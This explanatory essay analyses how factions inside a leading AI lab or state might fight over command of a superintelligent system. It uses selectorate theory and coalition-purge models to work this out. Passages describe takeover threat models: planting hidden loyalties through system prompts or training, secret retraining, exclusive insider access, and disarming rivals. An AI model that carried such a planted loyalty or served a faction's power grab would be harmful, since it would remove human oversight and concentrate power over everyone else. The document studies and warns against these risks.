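# Factional conflict over who commands superintelligence inside a winning laboratory or state

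## Command of a decisive AI system and why unity matters

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. Several laboratories have said they aim to build one. Some researchers think that whoever does so first could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology or other capability large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. They worry that the holder would then make its control so secure that no later person or event could undo it, which is called entrenchment or lock-in.

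The winner is the laboratory, state or joint project that holds the advantage. A laboratory has executives, founders, a board, safety researchers and investors, and a state has agencies and armed forces. These people often disagree about much smaller things than who directs a decisive AI system, yet people who make this argument usually treat the winner as a single actor, such as "America" or "the leading lab". Command is the practical ability to direct the AI system and to stop others from directing it, whether or not the law grants that authority. A faction is a group inside the winner that acts together to gain, keep or limit command. If factions fight over command before anyone has made it permanent, the outcome may be quite different from the one the argument predicts.

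### From a lead to permanent control

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, makes the argument in its note *AGI and World Government* (2026). The first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as people can, has to choose a constitution or model specification, which sets out how the system should behave and whose wishes count. According to the note, the obvious arrangement is for the project's governing board to have the final say on that document, including on unclear cases and amendments. By default, the project would then control its AGI and any later systems that AGI helps to build.

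Next comes an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, so each advance speeds up the next. If the explosion is large enough, AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, and the project can dominate the world unless other actors step in fast. Forethought suggests that the project might, for example, automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very rapidly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and sabotage anyone else's attempt at superintelligence. At that point the project would be a de facto world government. It would decide whether to give power back, which it could do by publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or handing them to political leaders.

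Forethought presents this as a possibility worth taking seriously, and holds its policy conclusions only weakly. The likelihood depends on how fast the intelligence explosion goes, how long it lasts and how little it relies on outsiders. The note does not claim that the project's control would be permanent. It recommends that any such project run under an interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after some years. To make their control permanent, the people in the project would also have to want that, agree on it and carry it through.

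Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, points out that the leading AI companies have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. She argues that a small lead could still become decisive, because once AI enormously speeds up AI research, the same gap in calendar time becomes a much larger gap in capability. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, supply numbers that help to test this. If algorithms become 3 times more efficient every year, efficiency after $t$ years is $E_0 \times 3^t$. If AI researchers raise the rate to 9 times a year, it is $E_0 \times 9^t$, and a year of progress at the old rate takes six months, because $9^{0.5} = 3$. A company six months ahead of its rival would then lead by a factor of 3, compared with $3^{0.5}$, about 1.7, at the old rate. This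 is a bigger lead but hardly a decisive one. Cotra's conclusion depends on the rate itself continuing to climb, with each generation of AI speeding up the next, and nobody yet knows how far that would go.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses the claim that the first country to reach AGI could dominate the globe, and cites writers who doubt it. The political scientist James Fearon thinks even a superintelligence would struggle against the countermeasures states could use to protect their nuclear deterrents. Others think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

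Even if the doubters are wrong and the lead is real, every step still assumes that the winner acts as one. To turn a lead into a decisive advantage, the project has to keep its methods and weights to itself, and one disaffected researcher with a copy of the weights could close much of the gap for a rival. To turn the advantage into command of the world, someone has to order the disarming of rivals, and everybody able to block the order has to let it through. Entrenchment requires even more unity, since the people in charge have to agree on what to make permanent and for whose benefit, and keep agreeing until they have done it. Forethought's own note briefly stops treating the winner as a single actor when it discusses private companies. There, Forethought warns that a chief executive could outwit the board and the largest shareholders, collude with them, or simply start ignoring them once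 AGI exists.

Heads of laboratories discuss the same possibility. In the week of 13 October 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described three scenarios for the control of advanced AI to his staff, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. In one, an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency audits the most powerful systems before release and monitors the world's use of computing power. Under what Altman called the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the main laboratories merge into one organisation resembling CERN, the European particle physics centre. Under the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one developer gets self-improving AI first and grows so strong that it can cut its rivals off from the chips they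 need. The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* reports that he said such a company could "melt everyone else's GPUs" and called the prospect terrible. By Infobae's account he leaned towards the agency, and OpenAI means to decide within a year which path to promote. Both articles are second-hand accounts of a private meeting, so their wording may not be exact. Neither reports Altman saying who inside the dominant company would give the order to melt the GPUs.

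It may also turn out that nobody inside the winner commands the system. Rendall and colleagues regard loss of human control as the new danger that an AI race adds to the familiar ones, and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has given a similar warning, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. They may be right, but a struggle between factions over command only makes sense if someone can command the AI, so this section assumes that it obeys whoever holds the controls and leaves open who that is.

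### The parties

Seven parties have some claim on command or some way to obstruct it.

| Party | What it can offer the others | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Daily direction of the project, and a chain of orders that staff already follow | Access to the system, and knowledge of what it can do |
| Founders | Votes, prestige and personal loyalty among the staff | Votes on major decisions, and their public backing |
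| Board | Lawful appointment of the chief executive | Approval of leaders, budgets and deals |
| Safety staff | Evidence that the system does what its operators intend | Test results, technical skill and silence |
| Investors | Money, and the computing power that money buys | The next round of funding |
| Civilian agencies | Contracts, licences and legal cover | Permission to export or sell |
| Armed forces | Protection against rivals, foreign and domestic | Protection, and obedience to orders |

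A party's influence depends on how much the others need what it contributes. The threat to withhold that contribution can be concrete. Inc. Russia reported that in June 2026 the US government placed export restrictions on the AI company Anthropic over possible vulnerabilities in its Fable model, and that the company closed access to the model for a time. The influence of safety staff is less visible. An executive who plans to use the system against strong opposition wants to know that it will obey him, and at present he has to ask safety staff, who may not share his plans.

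Some of these threats weaken as the system improves. Investors have less leverage once the system can earn the money the project needs. Researchers who walk out do the most damage before the system can replace them, and Stix and colleagues observe that a company could train AI workers not to strike. So a safety team or an investor who waits to see how things turn out may wait until a refusal no longer works.

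### The levers of command

A model's weights are a file that one person can copy and keep. An employee who leaves with a copy doesn't deprive the others of theirs, so having the weights helps someone gain command but does little to stop others from gaining it too. The weights also do nothing without hardware, and a large model needs a great many specialised chips to run at a useful scale.

A decisive AI system's chips need many people to pay for the data centres, supply them with power, repair them and guard them. *machine organizations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines an OpenAI that has replaced its chief executive, researchers and sales staff with AI, but where data-centre technicians still turn up because the company pays them only if they do. Stopping the hardware takes far fewer people than running it. A handful of people with access to the power supply or the cloud account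 could shut a model down even if they couldn't use it themselves.

If the system is obedient, the right to train and instruct it matters most, because training determines whom it obeys. A finished model also takes instructions from its system prompt, a standing text that precedes every request. Stix and colleagues point out that an employee free to write the system prompt could tell the model to always act in that employee's interest. They mention a loosely related case at Elon Musk's company xAI. According to press reports, which an xAI engineer seemingly confirmed, Grok 3's system prompt at one point included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Tampering with training could do more lasting harm, since a hidden loyalty might persist from one generation of models to the next.

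One well-placed person could do either of these things if the checks were weak enough. Cotra therefore proposes that companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company, set up internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to retrain the models in secret, and have an outside party verify all of this. The controls matter most, because a model that obeys the law could be retrained to stop doing so.

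Access credentials are the accounts, keys and permissions that let a person use the system, change it or lock others out. One administrator can hold them all, or an organisation can divide them so that two or more people have to act together. They are also the easiest means of control to lose, because whoever runs the account system can cancel everyone else's in minutes, so it matters who staffs the security team. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional scenario, the White House adds military and intelligence personnel to the security teams of the three leading AI companies. The companies continue to build the AI, but the state now has its own people close to the access controls.

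Legal title covers shares, board seats and the power to appoint and dismiss. A company's founding documents can give it to very few people. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that, under Anthropic's plan for its stock market listing, the seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so four form a majority. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes most of the board, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds nothing in the filing that gives the trust direct power to dismiss the chief executive. Legal title of any kind depends on other people acting on it. A board's vote to remove a chief executive has effect when the staff who manage the accounts, the guards and the payroll act on it, or expect a court to make them.

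Physical force has always required many willing people, such as soldiers and police, and states hold most of it. Forethought therefore thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government. The company's own government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take it over or threaten to. In an AI-enabled coup, a few people would use AI systems to do what once required many human helpers, so force would require fewer willing people.

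Running the system requires the weights, the hardware and the credentials. A faction can use formal authority or force to make the people who have them hand them over. The means of control that one person can hold also tend to be easy to use secretly, whereas it is difficult to move an army or a data centre without anyone noticing. A small faction would probably start with credentials and control over training. A faction backed by the law or the army is in a stronger position, provided it finds out in time.

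### Models that only insiders use

Whether it finds out in time depends a good deal on internal deployment, which Stix and colleagues define as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The most advanced systems will be deployed internally first, and some may never be released. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee has said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT came out. *AI Behind Closed Doors* expects such gaps to grow, because a company that can automate its own researchers may gain more from using a model than from selling it, and selling it also helps competitors. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) makes a similar argument and adds that companies will want their best systems for work too important or too risky to expose to outsiders.

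Inside the company, the whole staff might have access to the system, or a few teams, or only the leadership. In the narrowest case that Stix and colleagues list, the chief executive has access and the board doesn't. Keeping the group small reduces the chance of leaks and of misuse by junior staff, but it also means that the board, most of the safety team and the government may not know that there is anything to dispute. Insiders may also have a less restrained model than the public gets. Researchers at AI companies work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with every request, including harmful ones.

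Stix and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next system. The group might seek power deliberately or drift into it through uses that look harmless at first. Corporate abuse normally requires human go-betweens and leaves a paper trail, but this kind would involve much less of both. If the intelligence explosion came mainly from better software, the company also wouldn't have to buy conspicuous amounts of new hardware, so outsiders might get no warning.

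Much of this is conjecture, and the report acknowledges that the public knows little about internal use. The few known release delays involve models far weaker than the ones at issue. A year later, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) still finds no standard procedure for reporting on internal models, and it includes the concentration of power within laboratories among its concerns. Cotra proposes requiring companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. The main effect on the balance between factions would be to shorten the time in which a few insiders have a tool that their colleagues have never seen.

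### What a split leads to

Some splits inside the winning laboratory or state would keep the rest of the world safe by preventing the winner from locking anything in, but others would not.

Power may spread if a losing faction publishes the weights, takes them to a rival or calls in the government, or if the factions settle on terms that give each of them a veto. Forethought favours a multilateral project partly because, if several governments have meaningful control and one turns authoritarian, the others can oppose it. Outsiders would usually gain from a spread of power, although people who want to do harm could also use a published model.

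Power may instead pass to a smaller group. An executive and a handful of researchers could change the credentials and lock out the founders, the board and the safety staff along with everyone else. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, had already recognized that a human project has to guard against its own insiders. Forethought counts the move from one person in charge to a hundred million people with a say as a gain of eight orders of magnitude in breadth, and the move from hundreds of millions to all eight billion as only one more. On this measure, a takeover by one person inside a democratic government's project would eliminate nearly all the breadth.

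A split over command could also stall the project or lead the factions to fight. Each side might cancel the other's credentials, halt the training of new models or send guards to the data centres. A stall gives rivals time to catch up, which could restore a balance of power or just produce a different winner. In a fight, factions might use very capable AI systems against each other and endanger everyone else. Foreign governments would be watching too, and Forethought already thinks the prospect of a world government makes excluded countries more likely to steal model weights, cut corners on safety or launch strikes.

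One outcome can also turn into another. A deadlock between a board and a chief executive might last a week and end with one of them in sole command, but the winner's group would still have to hold together until it had made its control permanent. The result of the deadlock would depend on which means of control each side held at the start, and on what the engineers, officials and officers caught between them expected to get from each side.

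## Selectorate theory and the price of loyalty

An engineer or officer caught between two factions has to guess what each side would give him and whether it would keep giving once it had won. Selectorate theory offers a way to make that guess. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed it to explain why some rulers last longer than others, and set it out in full in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They wrote about governments, but the theory requires only a leader, a rival and a group of people whose support decides between them, so one can also try applying it to a laboratory.

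### Leaders, supporters and rewards

The selectorate is everyone who could become one of a leader's necessary supporters, and S is its size. The winning coalition is the supporters the leader must keep to stay in power, and W is its size. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the voting rules determine W. In an autocracy, the winning coalition may be a few generals and party bosses, while the selectorate is everyone whose rank or membership could let them take one of those places.

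Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, model the struggle for office as a repeated game. In each round the leader has a fixed revenue, R. She chooses her supporters and announces how much she will spend on public goods, which reach everyone (the rule of law, national defence), and on private goods, which go only to her coalition (monopolies, bribes, jobs for friends). She keeps whatever she doesn't spend. A challenger then names his own coalition and makes a rival offer, and the selectorate chooses between them. To win, the challenger must reduce the leader's support below W and gather at least W supporters himself.

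The size of W affects what kind of reward she offers. In one example from selectorate theory, a leader has \$1,000, and spending all of it would produce a public good worth \$20 to every member of society. If she needs ten supporters, she can give them \$100 each, which they prefer. If she needs a hundred, she can give them only \$10 each, and they prefer the public good. At fifty supporters, the two are worth the same. A leader who depends on a few people therefore tends to reward them privately and do little for anyone else. In a laboratory with a decisive AI system, the private rewards might be shares, titles or privileged use of the system. The public goods might be careful testing or wide access to what the system produces.

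### What one supporter costs

The challenger can always outbid the leader for one round, because he can offer to spend all of R while she wants to keep some of it. But he can't guarantee his supporters a place in his later coalition. Selectorate theory assumes that every member of the selectorate has some personal affinity with each candidate, from friendship to shared opinions. Everyone knows the affinities for the sitting leader, but those for the challenger become known only after he takes office. He then rebuilds his coalition from the people who suit him best, so a defector who helped him in has only a W/S chance of a lasting place. Otherwise, the defector collects one windfall and never receives private goods again. Supporters who understand this stay loyal for much less than the challenger offers, a tendency called the loyalty norm.

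The condition below simplifies the full model by leaving out public goods, treating affinities as negligible and assuming that supporters value money in proportion to its amount. It holds when W is at most (S + 1)/2.

Suppose the leader pays each supporter $z$ per period, and let $d$, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a supporter gives to the next period relative to the present one. If he stays, he expects $z + dz + d^2z + \dots$, which adds up to $z/(1-d)$. If he defects, he gets an equal share of the challenger's whole revenue now, $R/W$, and from the next period on a W/S chance of receiving $z$. He stays if

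$$\frac{z}{1-d} \;\ge\; \frac{R}{W} + \frac{d}{1-d}\cdot\frac{W}{S}\,z .$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-d$ and collecting the terms in $z$ gives the lowest payment that keeps him:

$$z = \frac{R}{W}\cdot\frac{1-d}{1-dW/S} .$$

With R = 100, W = 10 and d = 0.9, the challenger's opening offer is 10 to each supporter. If the selectorate has 20 members, the leader must pay each supporter z of about 1.82, so she spends about 18 and keeps 82. If it has 1,000 members, z falls to about 1.01, and she spends about 10 and keeps 90. The leader can pay less in the larger selectorate because a defector's chance of a lasting place under the new leader is one in a hundred, compared with one in two in the smaller one, so he has far more to lose by switching.

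Loyalty costs more when supporters are impatient. If the discount factor d falls to 0.5, the price of loyalty with a selectorate of 1,000 rises from 1.01 to about 5, because supporters give more weight to the immediate windfall from defecting and less to the future benefits they would lose.

The formula also assumes that the leader will still be in power to pay. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) studies what happens when supporters doubt this. It gives the example of Robert Mugabe, who kept the loyalty of Zimbabwe's army and elite for 37 years while the economy collapsed, and lost it when his health declined and his backers feared that his wife would succeed him. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that supporters in the example with a selectorate of 1,000 see a one in five chance each period that the leader will fall, and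 think the challenger would be secure once installed. Then z has to be about 2.8, nearly three times as much.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues note that in practice a new leader takes years to learn whom she can rely on, and until then her supporters can't be sure of keeping their places. On average, autocrats stay in office about twice as long as democratic leaders, and autocrats who survive the first few years often stay until old age or illness removes them. A founder who has run a laboratory with the same lieutenants for ten years is probably past the dangerous stage. A minister or newly promoted executive who takes command just as the lead becomes decisive would just be entering it.

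### Tests and critics

Nearly all the evidence comes from comparisons between countries, and most of it concerns what governments provide, which is only indirect evidence of what a supporter's loyalty costs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues used a data set on political regimes to grade coalition size (W) on a five-point scale, and used the way a country selects its legislature to estimate selectorate size (S). After controlling for income, region, year and level of democracy, they reported that growth, civil liberties, peace, health and education improve as W rises and S falls. Corruption was worse where W was small and S was large.

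Countries with a large W are mostly democracies, so a benefit that seems to come from W may come from something else about democracy. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found that the 2003 book had failed to separate the two. The book controlled for only the part of a country's democracy score that W and S did not explain, instead of the full score. This attributes to W any effect that W and democracy share, and Clarke and Stone prove that it biases the estimate for W exactly as leaving democracy out would.

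Clarke and Stone then reran the regressions with the actual scores. Larger coalitions had been associated with higher government spending in the original results (a coefficient of 2.32), but were associated with lower spending in the corrected ones (−4.47). Of the 70 coefficients the book reported, 28 lost their statistical significance and another 5 became significant with the sign reversed. The book had also claimed that living under the largest coalitions adds almost 13.5 years to life expectancy compared with the smallest, which they found was more than four times too high.

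*Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2008), a reply published the same year, accepted the statistical criticism but kept the theory. It dropped the faulty method and controlled for the elements of democracy other than W. W then had the predicted effect, which was statistically significant, on 28 of 31 public and private goods, and it explained more of the variation than the other elements did for 25 goods.

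Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, replaced the five-point scale with a finer one based on the V-Dem project's expert surveys. It averages four standardised scores: the independence of election monitors, the independence of opposition parties, the barriers to forming a party, and whether power passes by heredity or within an army or a single party. In their comparison on 30 measures of policy, it generally did better than eight common indicators of regime type, among autocracies as well as democracies.

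These results are respectable, but both come from the people who developed the theory. They also support the formula for the price of loyalty less than the idea that small coalitions lead to private rewards. The formula depends on W/S, and Clarke and Stone note that W and W/S had a correlation of 0.99 in the book's data. Those data therefore can't show whether a large pool of replacements has any effect beyond that of a small coalition, and the new indicator measures only W.

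Bausch (2015) tested the mechanism more directly, in an experiment on small groups. Leaders played a game against other groups, divided the winnings within their own group and then stood for re-selection. Leaders who needed few supporters tended to pay individuals privately, and their past backers received more in later rounds. Leaders who needed many supporters relied on public goods, and their backers gained no such advantage. Leaders with small coalitions also took more for themselves over time, which suggests that they narrowed their coalitions once they felt secure. The stakes were tiny compared with command of a superintelligence, but a small group resembles a laboratory's leadership more than a country does.

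The political scientists Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, also criticize the theory for assuming that every member of the selectorate has the same tastes, so that only a coalition's size matters, not who is in it. If that were right, all Communist states should resemble North Korea, where a narrow elite does little for the population. China and Vietnam also have narrow elites, yet both achieved fast growth and large reductions in poverty. Gallagher and Hanson conclude that a coalition's composition matters at least as much as its size. Their 2015 article, *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, adds that the theory's two central concepts lose much of their usefulness where formal rules for replacing a leader don't exist or don't count, and calls the theory a blunt instrument for understanding authoritarian rule.

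Both objections also apply to a laboratory. Ten safety researchers and ten investors would want very different things from a chief executive, even though W is ten in each case. And a struggle over command is likely to begin just when people stop agreeing on which rules decide who is in command.

### Who belongs to S and W in a laboratory

The theory's proponents apply it to companies. In a talk on Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, the speaker describes shareholders as a nominal selectorate, meaning the people who have at least a legal say in choosing the leader. But voting rights are a poor guide to who commands the AI system, because a pension fund with a million shares can vote against a chief executive but could not run the model.

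The winning coalition, W, is better defined as the people whose joint refusal would leave the leader's orders without effect. In a laboratory today, it would probably include the holders of the main credentials, the few researchers who know how to train the system, the head of security, enough directors to prevent the leader's dismissal, and whoever supplies the computing power. That might be one or two dozen people, though this is a guess. The selectorate, S, is everyone who could fill one of these places.

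The places aren't interchangeable, so a single ratio W/S won't do. Hundreds of people could serve as a director, and perhaps five could take over a training run halfway through. One can adapt the simplified formula by replacing W/S with the supporter's own chance of keeping his place under a challenger. With R = 100, W = 10 and d = 0.9 as before, his price is:

| Chance of keeping his place under the challenger | Payment needed per period |
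|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 |
| 50% | 1.82 |
| 90% | 5.26 |
| Certain | 10 |

The bottom row shows a researcher no leader could do without. He would keep his position under a new leader, so the current leader has to match the challenger's whole offer to keep him loyal. With one indispensable person and nine replaceable ones, she pays about 19 in total, compared with 10 if all ten were replaceable. If all ten were indispensable, she would pay out everything she had.

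The table also suggests that a chief executive who confines the best internal model to twenty trusted people hides her plans from the board and the government but makes those twenty very hard to replace. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that leaders want a large selectorate and a small coalition, while coalition members want a small selectorate. In a laboratory, executives would probably press for documentation and cross-training, and senior researchers would be slow to provide them. AI systems that can do the researchers' work would settle this dispute in the executives' favour.

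A board's votes are fairly expensive because its membership is small and fixed. Suppose a board has seven directors and a leader needs four. With the same R and d, the simplified formula puts the price of each at about 5.1, or 20.6 for the four. Directors might accept something other than money, such as a veto over some use of the system or a say in who gets access. If the company's charter requires six of the seven directors to agree before the board can dismiss the chief executive, she needs only two loyal directors to keep her post. The version of the model that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues work out for such cases puts her total payment at about 4.5. The rule might seem to guard against a hasty coup, but it would protect whoever already holds the post, including someone the board has good reason to remove.

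A cloud supplier raises the price of loyalty in another way. Any leader would need its chips, so it would lose little from a change of leader and can hold out for a good offer. It can also bring a leader down without a successor ready. The standard model doesn't allow this, because a challenger there must assemble a coalition of his own. The model's authors conjecture that without this requirement leaders would keep more supporters than they strictly need, so that a rival had to win over several at once. For a laboratory, that might mean contracts with two cloud suppliers, spare holders of the credentials and a few more friendly directors than the votes require. All of these use up money or influence, and each adds somebody who knows what is going on.

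### A national project

In a democracy, the nominal selectorate for a state-run project is the whole electorate, but the group that could actually direct the system is far smaller. It might consist of the head of government, the official who runs the project, the officers who guard the data centres and the engineers who operate them. Much of this group is easy to replace. Armies train officers to fill one another's posts, so the formula implies that a leader needs to offer any one officer little to keep them loyal. The engineers are harder to replace because they are as scarce in a state project as in a private one.

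*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a catastrophic scenario, which Carvalho considers unlikely, in which the leading AI companies become public-private partnerships inside the security state. He argues that it matters who controls the people who control the AI, as well as whether humans control it at all. Command of such a partnership would depend on supporters in both the company and the government. Company staff and officials would have different ideas about which leader they served, so a rival could look for allies in both groups. The leader would also have a larger coalition to satisfy, but in the simplified formula this adds surprisingly little to the total needed to keep the coalition loyal when the selectorate is large. With a selectorate (S) of 1,000, raising the coalition (W) from 10 to 100 increases the total from about 10.1 to 11.

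People who discuss AI risk on internet forums already use selectorate theory. They focus mostly on W, the size of the winning coalition, and argue that if AI lets a leader rely on fewer people, politics will favour an ever smaller group. Whether AI does this depends on how well it can replace the people a leader needs now.

### Where a company does not fit

The loyalty norm depends on the challenger being unable to credibly promise supporters a lasting place. In a company, he can often do so by signing a contract that guarantees a researcher's job and shares for five years, since a court will award damages if he breaks it. The researcher is then almost certain to keep his place or receive its value in money, so the leader has to pay close to the bottom row of the table. Shares an employee already owns also weaken the leader's hold, because the employee keeps them whoever is in charge.

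In the theory a supporter chooses between the leader and the challenger, but a researcher can also leave for another laboratory, as most of OpenAI's staff threatened to do in November 2023. If a rival would pay him 5 per period, the leader has to pay at least 5 to keep him, however large her selectorate is. Unlike a general, who can't take the country with him when he defects, a researcher may also take the weights.

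Selectorate theory concentrates on the case where supporters' affinities for a leader are small, but it allows that a leader can keep strongly attached supporters whatever she provides. That could describe early employees who have followed a founder for years. At the other extreme, no reward may win over a safety researcher who would object to the leader's plan, and the leader would have to persuade him, replace him or hide the plan from him.

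A leader has to pay more for loyalty in a laboratory than the formula suggests, in large part because of courts and rival employers, and a decisive lead weakens both. Few researchers would want to join a rival laboratory that had no prospect of catching up, and a court order has less force against a project that can defy the government. In the example, a researcher who could ask for 5 while he had somewhere else to go would then be worth between 1 and 2 to a leader with plenty of replacements.

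## Why a victorious group may purge itself, and where the purging stops

A leader whose supporters have become easy to replace may decide that she doesn't need all of them, and the supporters may decide the same about one another. Chapter 5 of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists this problem among the reasons a human organisation with a decisive strategic advantage might not use it to take over the world. Suppose a hundred people are in a position to seize power. Sixty of them could take it and shut out the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then shut out the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could shut out the other fifteen.

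Bostrom concludes that each of the hundred might have good reason to uphold established norms, since openly seizing power could set off a general unravelling. A single AI system that acts as one agent wouldn't face this problem. In an endnote he allows that the problem may return if a group of people controls the AI, though he thinks such a group might by then have new ways of binding itself to an agreement. Besides mistrust among insiders, he considers cost, uncertainty and risk aversion as deterrents, but he still thinks a large enough lead makes a takeover more likely.

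His argument doesn't explain where the purging stops. If every purge invites another, thirty-five people who foresee this should be as nervous as the original hundred. At some size, the members should leave one another alone because they all know that one purge would lead to more. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin worked out which groups have this property in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), a theoretical paper about regimes where no institution can enforce promises.

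### Which groups are safe from themselves

In their model each person $i$ has an amount of power, $\gamma_i$, and a group's power is the sum of its members' power. For a junta this might mean troops. In a laboratory it might mean credentials, loyal staff or control of the chips. The expulsion rule is a number $\alpha$, at least 1/2 and less than 1. A subgroup $Y$ can expel everyone else from a group $X$ if

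$$\sum_{i \in Y} \gamma_i \;>\; \alpha \sum_{i \in X} \gamma_i .$$

When $\alpha$ is 1/2, a majority of the power is enough, whatever number of people hold it.

In each round, one member proposes a smaller group, and the people in the proposed group vote. If those in favour have enough power, everyone outside the proposed group is permanently eliminated and the remaining members repeat the process. The game ends when no proposal passes. The final group then divides a fixed prize in proportion to power, so a person with power 3 in a group with total power 12 gets a quarter. Each person therefore wants above all to be in the final group, and then wants that group to have as little total power as possible. Each round slightly reduces every player's payoff. All players know each other's power and think ahead to the end of the game.

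A coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup is both strong enough to expel the rest and safe from a further purge. The definition refers to itself but isn't circular, because checking a group only requires knowing which smaller groups are self-enforcing. One person alone is self-enforcing because there is nobody left to expel, and larger groups can then be checked in order of size.

When members have nearly equal power, with no exact ties, and any majority of that power can expel the rest, a group of two is not self-enforcing, because the slightly stronger member expels the other. A group of three is self-enforcing. It takes two members to expel the third, and the weaker of those two refuses because his partner would then expel him. A group of four is not self-enforcing, because three members can expel the fourth and then be safe. Groups of five and six are not self-enforcing either, because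 three members are a majority of five, and in a group of six some three have slightly more than half the power. A group of seven is self-enforcing. A purge needs at least four members, and groups of four, five and six all collapse, so anyone who would lose his place in that later collapse votes against the purge.

In general, if a group of size $k$ is self-enforcing, the next self-enforcing size is the smallest one that $k$ people can't dominate, which is

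$$k' = \lfloor k/\alpha \rfloor + 1 ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Under majority rule this gives 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and so on. If expulsion takes more than two thirds of the power, it gives 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 17, 26, 40, 61, 92. A group of any other size shrinks to the smallest self-enforcing subgroup that can win.

| Starting group | Shrinks to, under majority rule | Shrinks to, under a two-thirds rule |
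|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 12 | 7 | 11 |
| 20 | 15 | 17 |
| 35 | 31 | 26 |
| 60 | 31 | 40 |
| 100 | 63 | 92 |

The stricter rule usually protects more people, but a group of thirty-five loses four members under majority rule and nine under the two-thirds rule.

Bostrom's sixty conspirators would therefore not stay sixty, because thirty-one of them could expel the other twenty-nine and stop there. If the twenty-nine can work this out beforehand, they won't support the first purge, and the remaining thirty-one don't have a majority of the original hundred. So fear of a second purge protects the hundred from a conspiracy of sixty, but not from one of sixty-three. A faction would need at least thirty-two members to purge the sixty-three, and any faction of thirty-two to sixty-two would itself be open to another purge.

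In the model, the winners share the prize in proportion to power, so they want weak partners. Among a hundred near-equals, the sixty-three weakest expel the thirty-seven strongest. Later work by the same economists finds that members of a junta may try to reduce their own power to be part of the final group. By this reasoning, a laboratory director might be wise to give up a credential that made his colleagues uneasy. The result depends heavily on the sharing rule, though, and under other rules the members may disagree about which coalition they want.

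The result also depends on there being no exact ties. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin set ties aside because real power is never precisely equal, but formal votes often are. If each member has one vote and expulsion takes more than half of the votes, a group of two is safe, because neither can outvote the other. A group of three is then unsafe, because two members can expel the third, after which neither can expel the other. The self-enforcing sizes become 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. A board of seven whose members could dismiss one another by simple majority would shrink to four, while seven people with nearly equal practical power would all stay. Large groups end up about the same size either way, but in a group as small as a laboratory's inner circle, it matters whether votes or access to the system decide who is expelled.

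### When some members are stronger

Suppose three people have powers 3, 4 and 5, and any group with more than half the total power can expel the rest. The total is 12, so nobody can rule alone. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then have more than half the remaining power and would expel the weaker. The weaker partner therefore refuses, and all three survive.

If the third member's power rises from 5 to 8, he holds more than half of the new total of 15, so he expels the others and rules alone. The group is as stable as before while his power is below 7, the combined power of the other two, and collapses once it passes 7. Something like this could happen in a laboratory without any visible struggle. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that chief executives or government officials could demand exclusive access to the most capable systems on grounds of security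 or productivity. Colleagues who agreed to a reasonable-sounding request for tighter security might unknowingly give the person making it enough power to expel them.

The other two could in principle stop the strongest member while his power is still 5 or 6, because together they have a majority. But the member with power 3 knows that once the strongest is gone, the member with power 4 will expel him. He would be purged by one colleague now or by another later, so he has little reason to act.

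Having the most power can also get a member expelled. With powers 3, 4, 5 and 10, the strongest member has 10 out of 22, slightly less than half. He could later expel anyone who joined him, so nobody does. The other three have 12 between them, enough to expel him, and they are safe from one another as before. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006), the working paper behind the 2008 article, gives general conditions under which the most powerful people end up outside the ruling coalition. An executive who was gaining power would be in the most danger just before his advantage became decisive.

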